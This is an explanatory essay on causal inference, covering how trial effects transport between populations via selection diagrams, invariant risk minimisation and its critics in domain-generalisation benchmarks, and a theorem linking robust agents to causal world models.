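Neither factor differs between the cities, so the trial result carries over unchanged. In the diagram, an arrow runs from S to skill, and no arrows leave skill. Adjusting for skill creates a problem because city and age become associated among people with equal skill. Adjusting for clinic visits caused a similar problem in the earlier example.

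New York's scores might also be higher for another reason. Suppose that skill depends on age exactly as in Los Angeles, but New York's population is older, with 40% young. The true effect is then 6.8. Using the trial result unchanged gives 4.4, and reweighting by skill gives about 5.9, which is closer but still wrong. As Pearl and Bareinboim stress, the recorded data can't distinguish the two explanations when age is missing. Choosing the right estimate therefore requires knowing why the scores differ.

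### A different response along the way

In the third case, Z lies between treatment and outcome. Suppose a drug reduces deaths partly by controlling blood pressure and partly in other ways, and New Yorkers' blood pressure responds to it differently. S has an arrow into blood pressure. New York has only observational records, and hidden factors there influence both who takes the drug and who dies. Splitting by blood pressure gives:

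P_new(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P_new(y | do(x), z) P_new(z | do(x))

Among people with the same treatment and the same blood pressure, the cities don't differ, so the first factor is P(y | do(x), z) from the trial. The second factor concerns only the drug's effect on blood pressure. If nothing hidden influences both of those, New York's records give it directly as P_new(z | x). So:

P_new(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P_new(z | x)

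Suppose that among treated patients in the Los Angeles trial, 10% of those with controlled blood pressure died, as did 30% of the others. The drug controlled blood pressure in 80% of patients, so 14% of the treated died. If New York's records show controlled blood pressure in only 50% of people who take the drug, treating everyone there would lead to 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20% mortality. The formula from the age case would give the wrong answer here because it weights by blood pressure among all New Yorkers, including those who don't take the drug.

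The derivation also requires that no hidden trait affect both blood pressure and death, which is a strong assumption. When Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues wrote *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (2019), they knew of no published case of anyone convincingly arguing that an effect was transportable only by adjusting for variables that the treatment affects.

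### Deciding whether an effect can be transported

All three derivations start with the effect P(y | do(x), s), where s means "in the new population", and transform it using the rules of the do-calculus. The effect is transportable if the rules lead to an expression in which s appears only in terms without a do. An analyst can then estimate the terms containing s from the new population's records, and the terms containing a do from the trial.

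*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) proved that this criterion is complete, so an effect that fails it can't be transported without further assumptions. The paper's algorithm returns either a transport formula or the part of the diagram that makes transport impossible.

The smallest case in which a causal effect cannot be carried over has a treatment that affects an outcome, a hidden factor that influences both, and an arrow from S into the outcome. Bareinboim and Pearl prove this with a pair of models, which we can illustrate with two lamps. A hidden switch, on half the time, controls the first lamp. In the study city, the second lamp lights only when either the first lamp or the switch is on, but not both. Without intervention, the first lamp is on exactly when the switch is, so the second lamp is always off. When an experimenter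 turns the first lamp on by hand, the second lights half the time.

In the new city the second lamp has different wiring, and the records show it always on. There are two possibilities:

- The second lamp lights whenever the first lamp and the switch agree.
- The second lamp is always on, whatever the others do.

Both wirings fit the new city's records perfectly, and both are compatible with everything anyone could learn in the study city, including by experiment. But if someone in the new city turns the first lamp on by hand, the second lamp lights half the time under the first wiring and always under the second. Only an experiment in the new city, or knowledge of its wiring, would reveal the true effect there.

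Either of two small changes to the diagram would remove the difficulty. Without the hidden factor, researchers could estimate the effect from the new city's own records and wouldn't need the trial. If S pointed into the treatment instead of the outcome, the trial result would apply to the new city unchanged, because differences in how people ordinarily come to be treated don't matter when an experimenter assigns the treatment.

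Several studies together can sometimes provide enough information to estimate an effect in a target population when no single study does. Pearl complains that standard meta-analysis, which mostly takes weighted averages of studies, amounts to "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". On this view, an analyst should take from each study only the components it shares with the target population.

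### Moving a learned model

A forecast can fail in a new place even when the causal effect carries over. Suppose a second hospital has the same kinds of patients and the same drug as the one with 1,000 patients, but assigns treatment by coin flip. The drug's effect is the same at both. But a model that learned at the first hospital to forecast 25% mortality for treated patients and 16% for untreated ones would be wrong at the second, where the rates would be 17.5% and 25%. It would wrongly forecast higher mortality for the treated group. A model that also took severity as an input would stay accurate, since the death rates for treated and untreated patients at each level of severity are the same at both hospitals.

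*Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues, 2024) lists other ways clinical prediction models go wrong when they are used in a new setting. Hospitals' record systems may define diagnostic codes differently, or a model developed on hospital patients may be used in community clinics. Doctors may also act on a good model's warnings and so change the outcomes it was trained to predict. Developers rarely use methods for anticipating these problems, and the review found only 18 papers to include.

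Training on varied data helps somewhat. Ploddi and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Reps, who fitted models to five healthcare databases, combined the models, and held out one database at a time for testing. The combined models ranked patients by risk more accurately on the unseen database, but the predicted risks still matched the actual rates poorly.

A retailer faces the same questions when it tests a discount email in one country, fits a model of its effect on spending, and wants to use the model in another. If customers there are older, it can reweight by age. If more of them hold loyalty cards only because the shops hand them out more freely, reweighting by card ownership adds an error. If spam filters there block more emails, the retailer can combine the trial's results for delivered and blocked emails with the new delivery rate. If a rival there already offers the same discount,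 customers may respond differently to the email, and the retailer probably needs a new trial. The model's accuracy in the first country doesn't help to tell these situations apart.

Models that combine effects from several studies need this kind of justification for each effect. In *Decision-analytical models as causal models*, Korf, Hunink and colleagues (2026) examine the models health economists use to compare treatments by cost and benefit. They show with a numerical example that a single violated assumption about one input can compromise the choice between treatments.

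### How much do recorded differences explain?

Reweighting works if the recorded variables capture every relevant difference between two populations. In *Beyond reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025) tested this assumption on two projects in which many laboratories replicated the same social-science experiments as closely as they could. The data cover 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites.

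For each hypothesis, they took every pair of sites that had tested it and used one site to predict the result at the other. They used all the data from the first site but only the participants' covariates (recorded traits such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology) from the second. With two standard adjustment methods, they predicted the second site's result and put a 95% prediction interval around it. If the covariates had captured all the relevant differences, about 95% of these intervals would have contained the actual result, but noticeably fewer did. Intervals that assumed no difference between the sites also contained the result less than 95% of the time, so the sites did differ, and adjusting for covariates didn't account for the difference.

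Other researchers have estimated how much covariates explain. Jin and colleagues cite an analysis of welfare-to-work experiments in which changes in covariates explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites. *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications* (2023) compared original studies with their replications and found that covariates and intermediate variables each contributed relatively little to the differences between their results. The unexplained part was sometimes large and could include subtle changes in how researchers delivered the treatment or measured the outcome, as well as unrecorded traits.

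However, in another multi-site dataset, researchers found that covariate adjustment gave estimates that were right on average across sites. Jin and colleagues reply that errors can cancel over many sites and still be sizeable at each one. Accuracy at each site seems more relevant to a hospital, which has to choose a treatment for its own patients.

Jin and colleagues did find that covariates can be used to predict how large the unrecorded differences are. They measured the shift in covariates between two sites, and the shift in outcomes among people with the same covariates, each on a standardised scale. The shift in outcomes was often the smaller of the two. This can be true even if covariates explain little of the discrepancy between the sites' results. If age hardly affects how people respond, even a big difference in age changes the result only slightly, and a modest shift in everything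 else can change it more.

An analyst can therefore treat the observed shift as a rough upper limit on the unobserved one and widen the prediction interval to match. These intervals contained the actual results about as often as they should, and they were much narrower than intervals that allowed for the worst case. The method doesn't show whether the unrecorded differences raise or lower the result, so it makes the stated uncertainty more accurate but doesn't correct the estimate.

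Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which many small accidents shift each site's population in no particular direction. These accidents affect recorded and unrecorded traits alike, so the size of the shift in recorded traits is evidence of the size of the shift in unrecorded ones. They expect this to hold where experimenters try to keep everything the same and don't fully succeed, but not where, say, one site recruits students and another deliberately recruits the middle-aged. Moving a model from a teaching hospital to a rural clinic looks more like the deliberate kind of change.

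Sites that agree to take part may also differ systematically from those that don't. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) compares this with patients who choose a treatment because they expect to benefit from it. If the sites that join a trial are those where the treatment works best, their average will overstate the effect elsewhere, even if each estimate is unbiased for its own site. The paper proposes a way to choose sites that guards against the worst shift of this kind, but an organisation can use it only before the experiments begin.

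### Can a trial justify action elsewhere?

The economist Angus Deaton and Nancy Cartwright argued in 2018 that people read too much into even well-run trials. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* summarises their case. Randomisation balances the treated and untreated groups only in expectation, so chance can leave any single trial unbalanced, especially a small one. An unbiased estimate can also be very imprecise, and an average effect may have little practical value if effects vary widely between individuals. *Randomised trials in context* describes a related argument of Cartwright's. A successful trial is good evidence that the treatment helped some participants, but the trial alone doesn't support the claim that it will help people elsewhere.

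The points about balance and precision concern the estimate inside the trial, and researchers can address them with larger samples and realistic error margins. Pearl and Bareinboim also hold that a trial result applies to people elsewhere only under additional assumptions, which a selection diagram records. They concede that drawing one takes more knowledge than drawing a causal graph for a single population, and that analysts may have only part of that knowledge. They reply that the analysis at least shows which knowledge is missing.

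It is unclear how often anyone knows enough to leave out an arrow from S, and the replication projects are discouraging. The laboratories used the same procedures and recorded the obvious traits, but their results still differed in ways those traits don't explain. An analyst who draws a diagram in which only age differs between two cities should expect to be wrong fairly often.

### Which measure of the effect carries over?

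Huitfeldt and colleagues raise a more technical objection. Suppose a trial finds that a drug cuts deaths from 20% to 10%, and in a new population 40% die without it. The drug will cut deaths there to 20% if the ratio of the two risks carries over, but only to 30% if the difference does. According to *Transporting*, researchers used to extrapolate by assuming a constant ratio.

Selection diagrams avoid this choice by requiring something stronger. Among people with the same recorded traits, the two populations must have the same risk with the drug and the same risk without it. The analyst therefore has to account for every cause of death that differs between the populations, including causes unrelated to how well the drug works. Huitfeldt and colleagues think this is rarely realistic. They imagine a trial showing that homeopathy has no effect on heart disease. If unrecorded causes of heart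 disease differ in another country, a user of selection diagrams apparently can't predict homeopathy's effect there, although most people would expect it to have none.

Huitfeldt and colleagues prefer to ask how often a treatment switches a person's outcome. If a drug causes a rash in 10% of the people who wouldn't otherwise have had one, and prevents none, it raises the rate in a population where 5% already have rashes to 14.5%, which is 2.9 times as high. Applying that ratio to a population where 50% have rashes would give an impossible 145%. The proportion without a rash falls from 95% to 85.5% in the first population and from 50% to 45% in the second, a ratio of 0.9 in both. They therefore recommend comparing the proportions who escape the outcome if a treatment causes it, and the proportions who suffer it if a treatment prevents it. They also quote the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide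 to reviewing medical trials, which reports empirical evidence that the risk ratio for the bad outcome is the more consistent one when a treatment aims to prevent it.

Their approach needs fewer variables, since the analyst only has to account for those that determine who responds. For codeine, these include a drug-metabolising gene whose variants differ in frequency between Norway and Japan. But it also relies on different assumptions. The method covers only yes/no outcomes, and it can be badly biased if a treatment causes the outcome in some people and prevents it in others, as in the heart-transplant example.

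Pearl and Bareinboim had anticipated part of this. They describe their theorems as a worst-case analysis, in which any variable might alter the effect, and note that assuming fewer interactions, or effects that run in only one direction, would make more effects transportable. Cinelli and Pearl took this approach in 2021, using trials of vitamin A and childhood mortality in Indonesia and Nepal. *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?* reports that their method needs only some of the mechanisms to match, but assumes restrictions on how the causes of death combine. Selection diagrams can also handle the homeopathy example. An analyst who believes that the remedy does nothing to anybody can delete the arrow from the remedy to heart disease, which makes the effect zero in every country. An average effect of zero in the trial can't prove that assumption, but it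 is easy to accept given what people know about homeopathy.

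## The view that relationships stable across settings are causal

To draw a selection diagram, an analyst must already know which mechanisms differ between two populations. Other researchers instead use the differences between populations to learn what causes what. They call each setting that supplied data, such as a hospital, a country or a year, an environment. They assume that causal mechanisms mostly stay fixed across environments, while accidental associations shift.

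*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) explains the idea with photographs of cows and camels. Cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, so a network can learn to classify the animals by background colour, and it will then misclassify a cow on a beach. Suppose 80% of the cows are on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's. The association is strong in both, but its strength varies, which suggests that it is an accident of where people take photographs. Developers usually pool and shuffle their data before training, which removes the information needed to detect this variation.

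In a structural causal model, an intervention on one variable leaves the equations for the other variables unchanged. So if nothing has interfered with the equation for Y itself, Y should have the same distribution in every environment among cases with the same values of all Y's direct causes. The economist Trygve Haavelmo discussed this property in 1944. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) turned it into a method for finding causes by searching for relationships that stay the same across environments.

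### A cause and a symptom in one regression

In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. X₁ could be exposure to a pollutant, Y could be lung damage, and X₂ could be a score for coughing.

- X₁ = noise with variance s
- Y = X₁ + noise with variance s
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The value of s differs between environments. An analyst who wants to predict Y can regress it on X₁, on X₂ or on both:

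| Regression | Weight | s = 10 | s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | s/(s + ½) | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Both: weight on X₁ | 1/(s + 1) | 0.091 | 0.048 |
| Both: weight on X₂ | s/(s + 1) | 0.909 | 0.952 |

X₁ differs from Y by an error with variance s, and X₂ differs from Y by an error with variance 1. To predict Y best, the regression on both variables weights each in inverse proportion to its error variance, so X₂ gets more weight in settings where s is larger. Only the regression on X₁ alone gives the same weight in every setting.

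Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average error on the pooled data. With equal amounts of data from the two environments, it gives X₁ a weight of 1/16 and X₂ a weight of 15/16. The mean squared error is then below 1 in both environments, compared with 10 and 20 for the regression on X₁ alone. Anyone who tested both rules on more data from the same environments would choose the one learned from the pooled data.

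The pooled rule does badly if s falls. At s = 0.1 its error is 0.88, compared with 0.1 from X₁ alone. It also misleads anyone who reads its weights as effects. A cough medicine that lowered X₂ by 16 points would lower the predicted lung damage by 15 but would not change the actual damage. Arjovsky and colleagues conclude that the stable rule correctly describes how Y responds to interventions on each input. They find this attractive because statisticians can test stability.

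### Invariant causal prediction

Peters and colleagues' method is a search through sets of variables:

1. List every subset of the recorded variables, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, regress Y on it and test whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors are the same in every environment.
3. Discard the subsets that fail the test, and report only those variables that belong to every subset that passed.

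Suppose two hospitals supply data in which Y = X₁ + noise, with noise variance 1 at both. X₁ varies more at the first hospital, and X₂, a noisy measure of Y, is noisier at the second. The empty set fails because Y varies more at the first hospital. X₁ alone passes because its weight is 1 and the error variance is 1 at both. X₂ fails, alone or with X₁. The method therefore reports X₁ as a cause.

If X₁ had the same distribution at both hospitals, Y would too, and the empty set would also pass. No variable would then belong to every passing set, so the method would report none. It also reports none whenever there is only one environment.

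The method reports only variables that belong to every subset that passes its test, and this limits the chance of naming a false cause. If the test wrongly rejects a stable subset at most 5% of the time, the full set of Y's direct causes passes with probability at least 95%, because that set is stable. Whenever it passes, it contains every reported variable. The chance of naming even one false cause is therefore at most 5%. The analyst doesn't need a causal graph or to know how the environments differ.

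Peters and colleagues applied the method to data from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varied more in the knockout data than in ordinary data, so the method rejected the empty set of predictors. But the gene's relationship to a second gene's activity did not change significantly, which left the second gene as a candidate cause.

The guarantee assumes that no environment affects Y directly, which would be false if, for example, better nursing at one hospital directly improved survival. The basic version also assumes that no hidden variable affects both Y and its causes. Computation is another limit, because the number of subsets doubles with each added variable and passes a million at 20. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, add that the reported set is often empty in practice, for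 example because the environments are too similar or a hidden confounder affects Y.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Searching through subsets is no use for photographs, since no subset of pixels is "the cow". Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a neural network to construct the stable features itself. They split the predictor into a part Φ, which turns the raw input into features, and a part w, which predicts Y from those features. With R_e for the average error in environment e, their objective is:

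min over Φ and w of Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), subject to w being the best possible predictor on top of Φ in every environment e

If Φ keeps the background colour, the best w for one country differs from the best w for the other, and the constraint fails. If Φ keeps only the animal's shape, one w can be best in both countries. The result is an invariant predictor, a rule that is best in every environment, given the features it uses.

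Checking the constraint exactly would take a separate optimisation at every step of training. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty. Φ now outputs the prediction directly, and w is just the number 1:

min over Φ of Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ‖∇_{w | w = 1} R_e(w·Φ)‖² ]

The gradient measures how quickly the error in environment e would change if someone multiplied every prediction by a number slightly different from 1. A gradient of zero means that no such rescaling would reduce the error in that environment. The constant λ sets how much accuracy to give up for stability.

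The regression example shows the penalty at work. With the pooled weights of 1/16 and 15/16, the error would fall if one shrank the predictions slightly where s = 10 and stretched them slightly where s = 20, so both environments incur a penalty. For general weights a on X₁ and b on X₂, the gradient is zero when

s[(a + b)(1 − a − b) + b(1 − b)] = b²

The right side doesn't depend on s, so the equation can hold for two different values of s only if both sides are zero. Then b = 0, and a is either 1 or 0. Two environments therefore leave only the regression on X₁ and the useless rule that always predicts zero.

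Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits, which the network had to sort into 0–4 and 5–9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so no classifier could exceed 75% accuracy from shape alone. Then they coloured each digit red or green. Colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
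|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Ordinary training produced a network that mostly classified by colour and did far worse than chance when the association between colour and label reversed. A network trained with IRMv1 came close to the accuracy of one that never had access to colour. Unlike the training data in Khanzadeh and colleagues' coloured digits, the data here gave a reason to prefer shape, because the strength of the association between colour and label varied.

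For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a predictor invariant across enough sufficiently varied training environments is invariant across all environments. They looked for a similar theorem for nonlinear models but could not find one.

### How the method fails

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments are enough. In their model, some features have the same relationship to the label in every environment, and others have a relationship that changes between environments. They assume unlimited data from each environment, so there is no sampling error.

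In the linear case, the full objective gives exactly the best stable predictor if the environments outnumber the changeable features. Otherwise the solution relies on changeable features, and some predictor that uses only those features has a lower training error than the best stable one. The regression example had one changeable feature and two environments, which is just enough. But a photograph might have thousands of changeable features, and few datasets come from thousands of environments.

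In the nonlinear case, they prove that some predictor satisfies the penalised objective almost perfectly and is nearly indistinguishable from the best stable predictor on the training data. Yet the same predictor matches an ordinarily trained one on almost every input from a sufficiently different environment, and its accuracy there is close to zero if the changeable associations reverse. This is possible because the penalty applies only where there are training data, so a flexible network can follow the stable features in those regions and the changeable ones everywhere else.

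The penalty also isn't equivalent to the constraint it replaces. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the coloured digits to two yes/no features, shape and colour. Shape matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. Colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test environment. They compared ordinary training, the full objective and the linear version that IRMv1 approximates, using squared error:

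| Method | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full objective | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear version | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The full objective works as intended, but the linear version does worse on the test than ordinary training. Its predictions run from −1 to 1, and it predicts 0.96 when shape and colour both point to the positive label. That is slightly too high, since the correct averages are 0.95 and 0.93 in the two training environments. When only shape points to the positive label, it predicts 0.29, which is too low, since the correct averages are 0.38 and 0.50. The two errors cancel, so rescaling all the predictions together would not help, and the penalty is zero. In the test environment, shape and colour give no evidence about the label when they agree, so the prediction of 0.96 is badly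 wrong. Kamath and colleagues show that the problem can persist even with infinitely many training environments.

### Against ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had helped develop invariant risk minimisation, then built DomainBed, a testbed for comparing methods for predicting in new environments. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) describes the testbed, which has seven datasets, nine algorithms and three ways of choosing settings such as λ. Ordinary training, when carefully implemented, matched the best published results on all the datasets.

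They also argued that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its hyperparameters. Invariant methods have difficulty meeting this requirement. On the coloured digits, a developer who chose λ for accuracy on held-out training images would choose a value near zero, because relying on colour gives higher accuracy on those images.

Arjovsky and colleagues had half expected ordinary training to do well on photographs. If people label photographs by looking at them, and do so in the same way everywhere, then the link from photograph to label is a stable mechanism. DomainBed also contains few tests of the problem that invariant methods address. The benchmark paper *Spawrious* (2023) points out that, apart from the coloured digits, DomainBed's datasets don't deliberately tie labels to misleading features.

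*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added misleading features to medical data. Methods designed to generalise across settings clearly beat ordinary training only when the misleading association was so strong that ordinary training did worse than chance once the association reversed. Even then, they did poorly compared with a model trained without the misleading feature.

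All these comparisons concern algorithms that try to find stable features. The algorithms may be bad at finding causes, and causes might predict well once found. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this possibility by choosing the causal features by hand. They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several environments. They used published research and expert advice to draw up a strict list of causal features for each task and a longer list of "arguably causal" ones.

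For diabetes, the strict list included education, sex and having been a smoker. Obesity and diet were listed as only arguably causal, because a diagnosis also changes how people eat and what they weigh. High blood pressure appeared on neither list, since diabetes raises its risk.

They trained thousands of models on each kind of feature set and tested them in unfamiliar environments. Models with all the features were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, within statistical error, both in their original environments and in new ones. The causal features also did not make accuracy more stable. In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly more with the strict causal features than with all the features. In the one task where it dropped less with the causal features, this was because the model predicted the most common outcome for everybody.

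In all five tasks where the researchers had identified effects of the outcome, adding those effects to the causal features improved accuracy in new environments. Invariant risk minimisation and four related methods did no better than ordinary models on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of the six tasks where the researchers applied it.

Some features could have been misclassified, so Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time and also tried 500 random subsets of the features in each task. Almost none of these smaller sets did better than the full set. The exception was predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly. In that task, accuracy in new environments improved when they left out the skill that the question tested, which is about as clear a cause as any feature in the study.

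The strict lists were often very short, though. For predicting deaths in hospital, the researchers compared 5 causal features with a full set of 7,491, which naturally held more information. The comparison is a fair test of the advice "use only the causes", but it doesn't show that causal relationships are less stable than others. Nastl and Hardt say their findings don't contradict the theory, but that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like these. They also note that social scientists never expected causal effects to be universal. Smaller classes, for example, improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California.

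### The defenders' replies

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined three of the 16 tasks and found that many features on the causal lists had the least stable relationships to the outcome. Income's relationships with birthplace and race, for instance, changed a lot between environments. Many features on neither list had relationships to the outcome that hardly changed. They infer that the lists were wrong or that hidden confounders distorted the relationships, so the original study never tested predictors with the stability that the theory assumes.

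They also simulated data in which a set of non-causal features reversed its relationship to the outcome, and the model with only the causal feature performed best. But as they wrote the simulation, the equation that produces the outcome includes the "non-causal" features. The simulation therefore shows the value of stable features, which nobody disputes, more than the value of causal ones.

Their reply seems right about the theory, but it weakens the practical advice. If two researchers can't pick out the features with stable relationships after consulting the literature and a medical practitioner, other developers will struggle too.

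Another reply is that the benchmarks are too easy. In most of them, models that are more accurate in the original environment are also more accurate in new ones, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that this pattern shows that a benchmark is unsuitable, because relying on a misleading feature should raise accuracy in the original environment and lower it elsewhere. According to an earlier paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), a benchmark can reward causal features only if the non-causal associations reverse, or at least become much weaker, in the new environment.

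Averages can also hide failures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched the test data of widely used benchmarks for groups of similar examples in which accuracy on the line does not hold. It found such groups across the benchmarks, some of them large. A hospital's model could therefore do well overall and still get worse for a sizeable group of patients as its overall accuracy improved. Similarly, the causal method in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) was only competitive with other methods on average, but it had the best accuracy in the worst environment, where the theory predicts an advantage.

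Kostin and colleagues analyse more quantitatively when stability helps. They study a developer who has plenty of data from the original environment and a few labelled cases from the new one. In their example, the developer wants to predict skin cancer and has data on two causes and two symptoms. The populations differ in skin tone, which changes how the first symptom appears, and nobody knows whether it also changes the second. The developer can predict from the causes alone, or from the causes and the second symptom. Including the second symptom gives better predictions if skin tone doesn't affect it.

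Data from the original population can't show whether the symptom is unaffected, so the developer needs the new cases to choose between the candidate models. For linear models, Kostin and colleagues prove that the choice is reliable if the best candidate's error in the new population is lower than the others' by more than about log(M)/n, where M is the number of candidates and n is the number of new cases. The original data must also be plentiful, and the inputs must not differ too much. When the difference in error is smaller, no algorithm can reliably choose the better model. Large shifts produce large differences in error, so causal knowledge helps most when the new environment is very different and the developer has only a few cases from it.

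This agrees with the experiments. Ordinary training on all the features is a reasonable default when environments differ mildly, as they do in most benchmarks so far. A developer who has reason to expect a particular association to reverse should remove it or at least test for it. Nastl and Hardt themselves suggest that causal methods may help to predict hospital deaths after the record system changes.

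### Stable predictions and wrong effects

The evidence so far concerns whether causal features predict well in new settings. Researchers often conflate this with a separate claim, that a predictor that works equally well in every setting correctly estimates the effects of actions. None of these benchmarks tests the second claim, because they score forecasts without comparing them with experiments. If a confounder acts the same way in every setting, a predictor can work equally well in all of them and still be wrong about the effects of actions.

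In one version of the earlier hospital example, the treatment does nothing, doctors withhold it from frail patients, and nobody records frailty. Ten such hospitals could have shares of severe cases ranging from 10% to 90%, but doctors with the same habits and, at each level of severity, the same proportion of frail patients. At each level of severity, the death rates for treated and untreated patients in all ten would then match those in the original hospital.

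The best predictions of death from treatment and severity are the same in all ten hospitals. A model that makes these predictions satisfies the constraint of invariant risk minimisation exactly, and it would forecast accurately in an eleventh hospital of the same kind. But someone who used it to decide whether to treat patients would conclude that the treatment saves 10 in every 100 severe patients and 5 in every 100 mild ones, when its true effect is zero.

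The relationship would change if someone intervened on treatment. If one hospital assigned treatment by coin flip, frail patients would be equally common in both groups, and 32% of severe patients and 9% of mild ones would die whether or not they were treated. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that predictors are causal if they are invariant across all environments, which by their definition include every possible intervention on the inputs. Ten hospitals with identical habits include no intervention on treatment.

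Invariant causal prediction, in a version for yes/no outcomes, would avoid this mistake. Severity alone also predicts death equally well in all ten hospitals, so the method would identify severity as a cause without supporting any conclusion about treatment. But a hidden confounder can mislead it too. Suppose the hidden switch that controls the two lamps is on half the time in one building and 80% of the time in another. The second lamp is on more often in the second building, so the empty set of predictors fails the method's stability test. In both buildings the second lamp is on exactly when the first is, so the set containing the first lamp passes. The method therefore identifies the first lamp as a cause of the second, although turning the first on by hand would not affect the second. Peters and colleagues exclude this case by an assumption about hidden variables, which the records from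 the two buildings can't confirm.

A stable feature may be an effect of the outcome. In Arjovsky and colleagues' digits, the shape determines the label, apart from the random flips, and the label determines the colour. Kamath and colleagues' simplified version generates both shape and colour from the label. With the same settings, the two versions yield the same data in every environment, and a method that works perfectly will select shape in both. Changing the shape would change the label only in the first version. Similarly, the unaffected symptom of skin cancer improves the forecast in both populations, but removing the symptom would not cure the cancer.

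Who gets treated does not vary across the ten hospitals. If one of them treated every severe patient, its treated group would include all the frail ones, and 32% of the group would die instead of 30%. With enough patients, an analyst could tell from that difference that something other than the treatment was affecting the comparison. Stability across settings is therefore good evidence of an effect only when the treatment varied between them for reasons unrelated to the patients' prospects. An analyst who claims that it did is using the hospital as an instrument, like the randomly mailed invitations, and has to defend the same kind of assumption.

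## The view that capable models have already learned causal structure

Some researchers argue that a model's competence is itself evidence of causal knowledge, whether or not anyone gave the model a causal graph. A model that predicts deaths equally well in ten hospitals can still be wrong about a treatment's effect if the doctors in all ten decide whom to treat in the same way. But suppose it also predicted well after one hospital began treating everybody, another stopped treating anybody and a third assigned treatment by coin flip. That success would be hard to explain unless the model contained the right information about what the treatment does.

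Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a theorem based on this idea in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. If the range of changes in a system's surroundings is wide enough, any system that copes with all of them must have learned a causal model. This wasn't obvious beforehand, because neural networks exploit many regularities besides causal ones, so a network might have coped with the changes in some other way.

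### What the theorem assumes

In this theorem, an agent is anything that makes decisions to achieve an objective, including an ordinary classifier. It observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a score that depends on the decision and the state of the world. The theorem assumes that the decision doesn't affect the world, just as a forecast of a patient's death doesn't change whether the patient dies. It also excludes tasks in which one decision is best in all circumstances, since an agent could do those without knowing anything about the world.

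An agent's regret is the gap between its expected score and the best possible expected score. A regret bound of δ means this gap is at most δ in every situation under consideration.

Those situations come from a family of shifts. The simplest shifts change a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, for example by fixing its value or flipping it. The family also includes lotteries, in which one such change happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent knows which shift or lottery is in force. This makes its task easier, so it would still need all the knowledge it needs here if it had to detect the shift itself.

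For almost all tasks, the decisions of an agent with zero regret across the whole family determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence the score. If the regret is small but not zero, the decisions determine an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may lack the arrows for weak effects. Conversely, anyone with a good causal model can work out low-regret decisions from it.

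### Recovering the model from the agent's switches

The proof works by finding the point where the agent changes its decision. For example, suppose a forecaster knows nothing about a patient at the original hospital and scores a point for correctly predicting whether the patient will live or die. An analyst who can see only the forecaster's predictions wants to know m, the mortality if the hospital treated everyone.

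The analyst sets up a lottery. With probability q, the hospital follows a policy of treating everyone. Otherwise, some disaster kills the patient. The chance of death is then qm + (1 − q). When q is 0, death is certain and the forecaster predicts it. As q rises, the chance of death falls, and a forecaster with zero regret switches to predicting survival when that chance reaches one half. If the switch happens at q*, then:

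q*m + (1 − q*) = 1/2, so m = 1 − 1/(2q*)

The analyst can repeat this with a policy of treating no one. The hospital's records fitted two stories, one in which doctors chose only by severity and the drug works, and one in which they also withheld it from frail patients and it does nothing. A zero-regret forecaster would switch at different points in each:

| | Mortality, all treated | Switch | Mortality, none treated | Switch |
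|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | 17.5% | 0.606 | 25% | 0.667 |
| Drug does nothing | 20.5% | 0.629 | 20.5% | 0.629 |

To recover a whole causal graph, the analyst fixes every variable except one and uses lotteries to measure the free variable's probabilities. If those probabilities change when the analyst changes one fixed variable, the analyst draws an arrow from that variable to the free one. The analyst starts with the variables that directly affect the score and works back through their causes.

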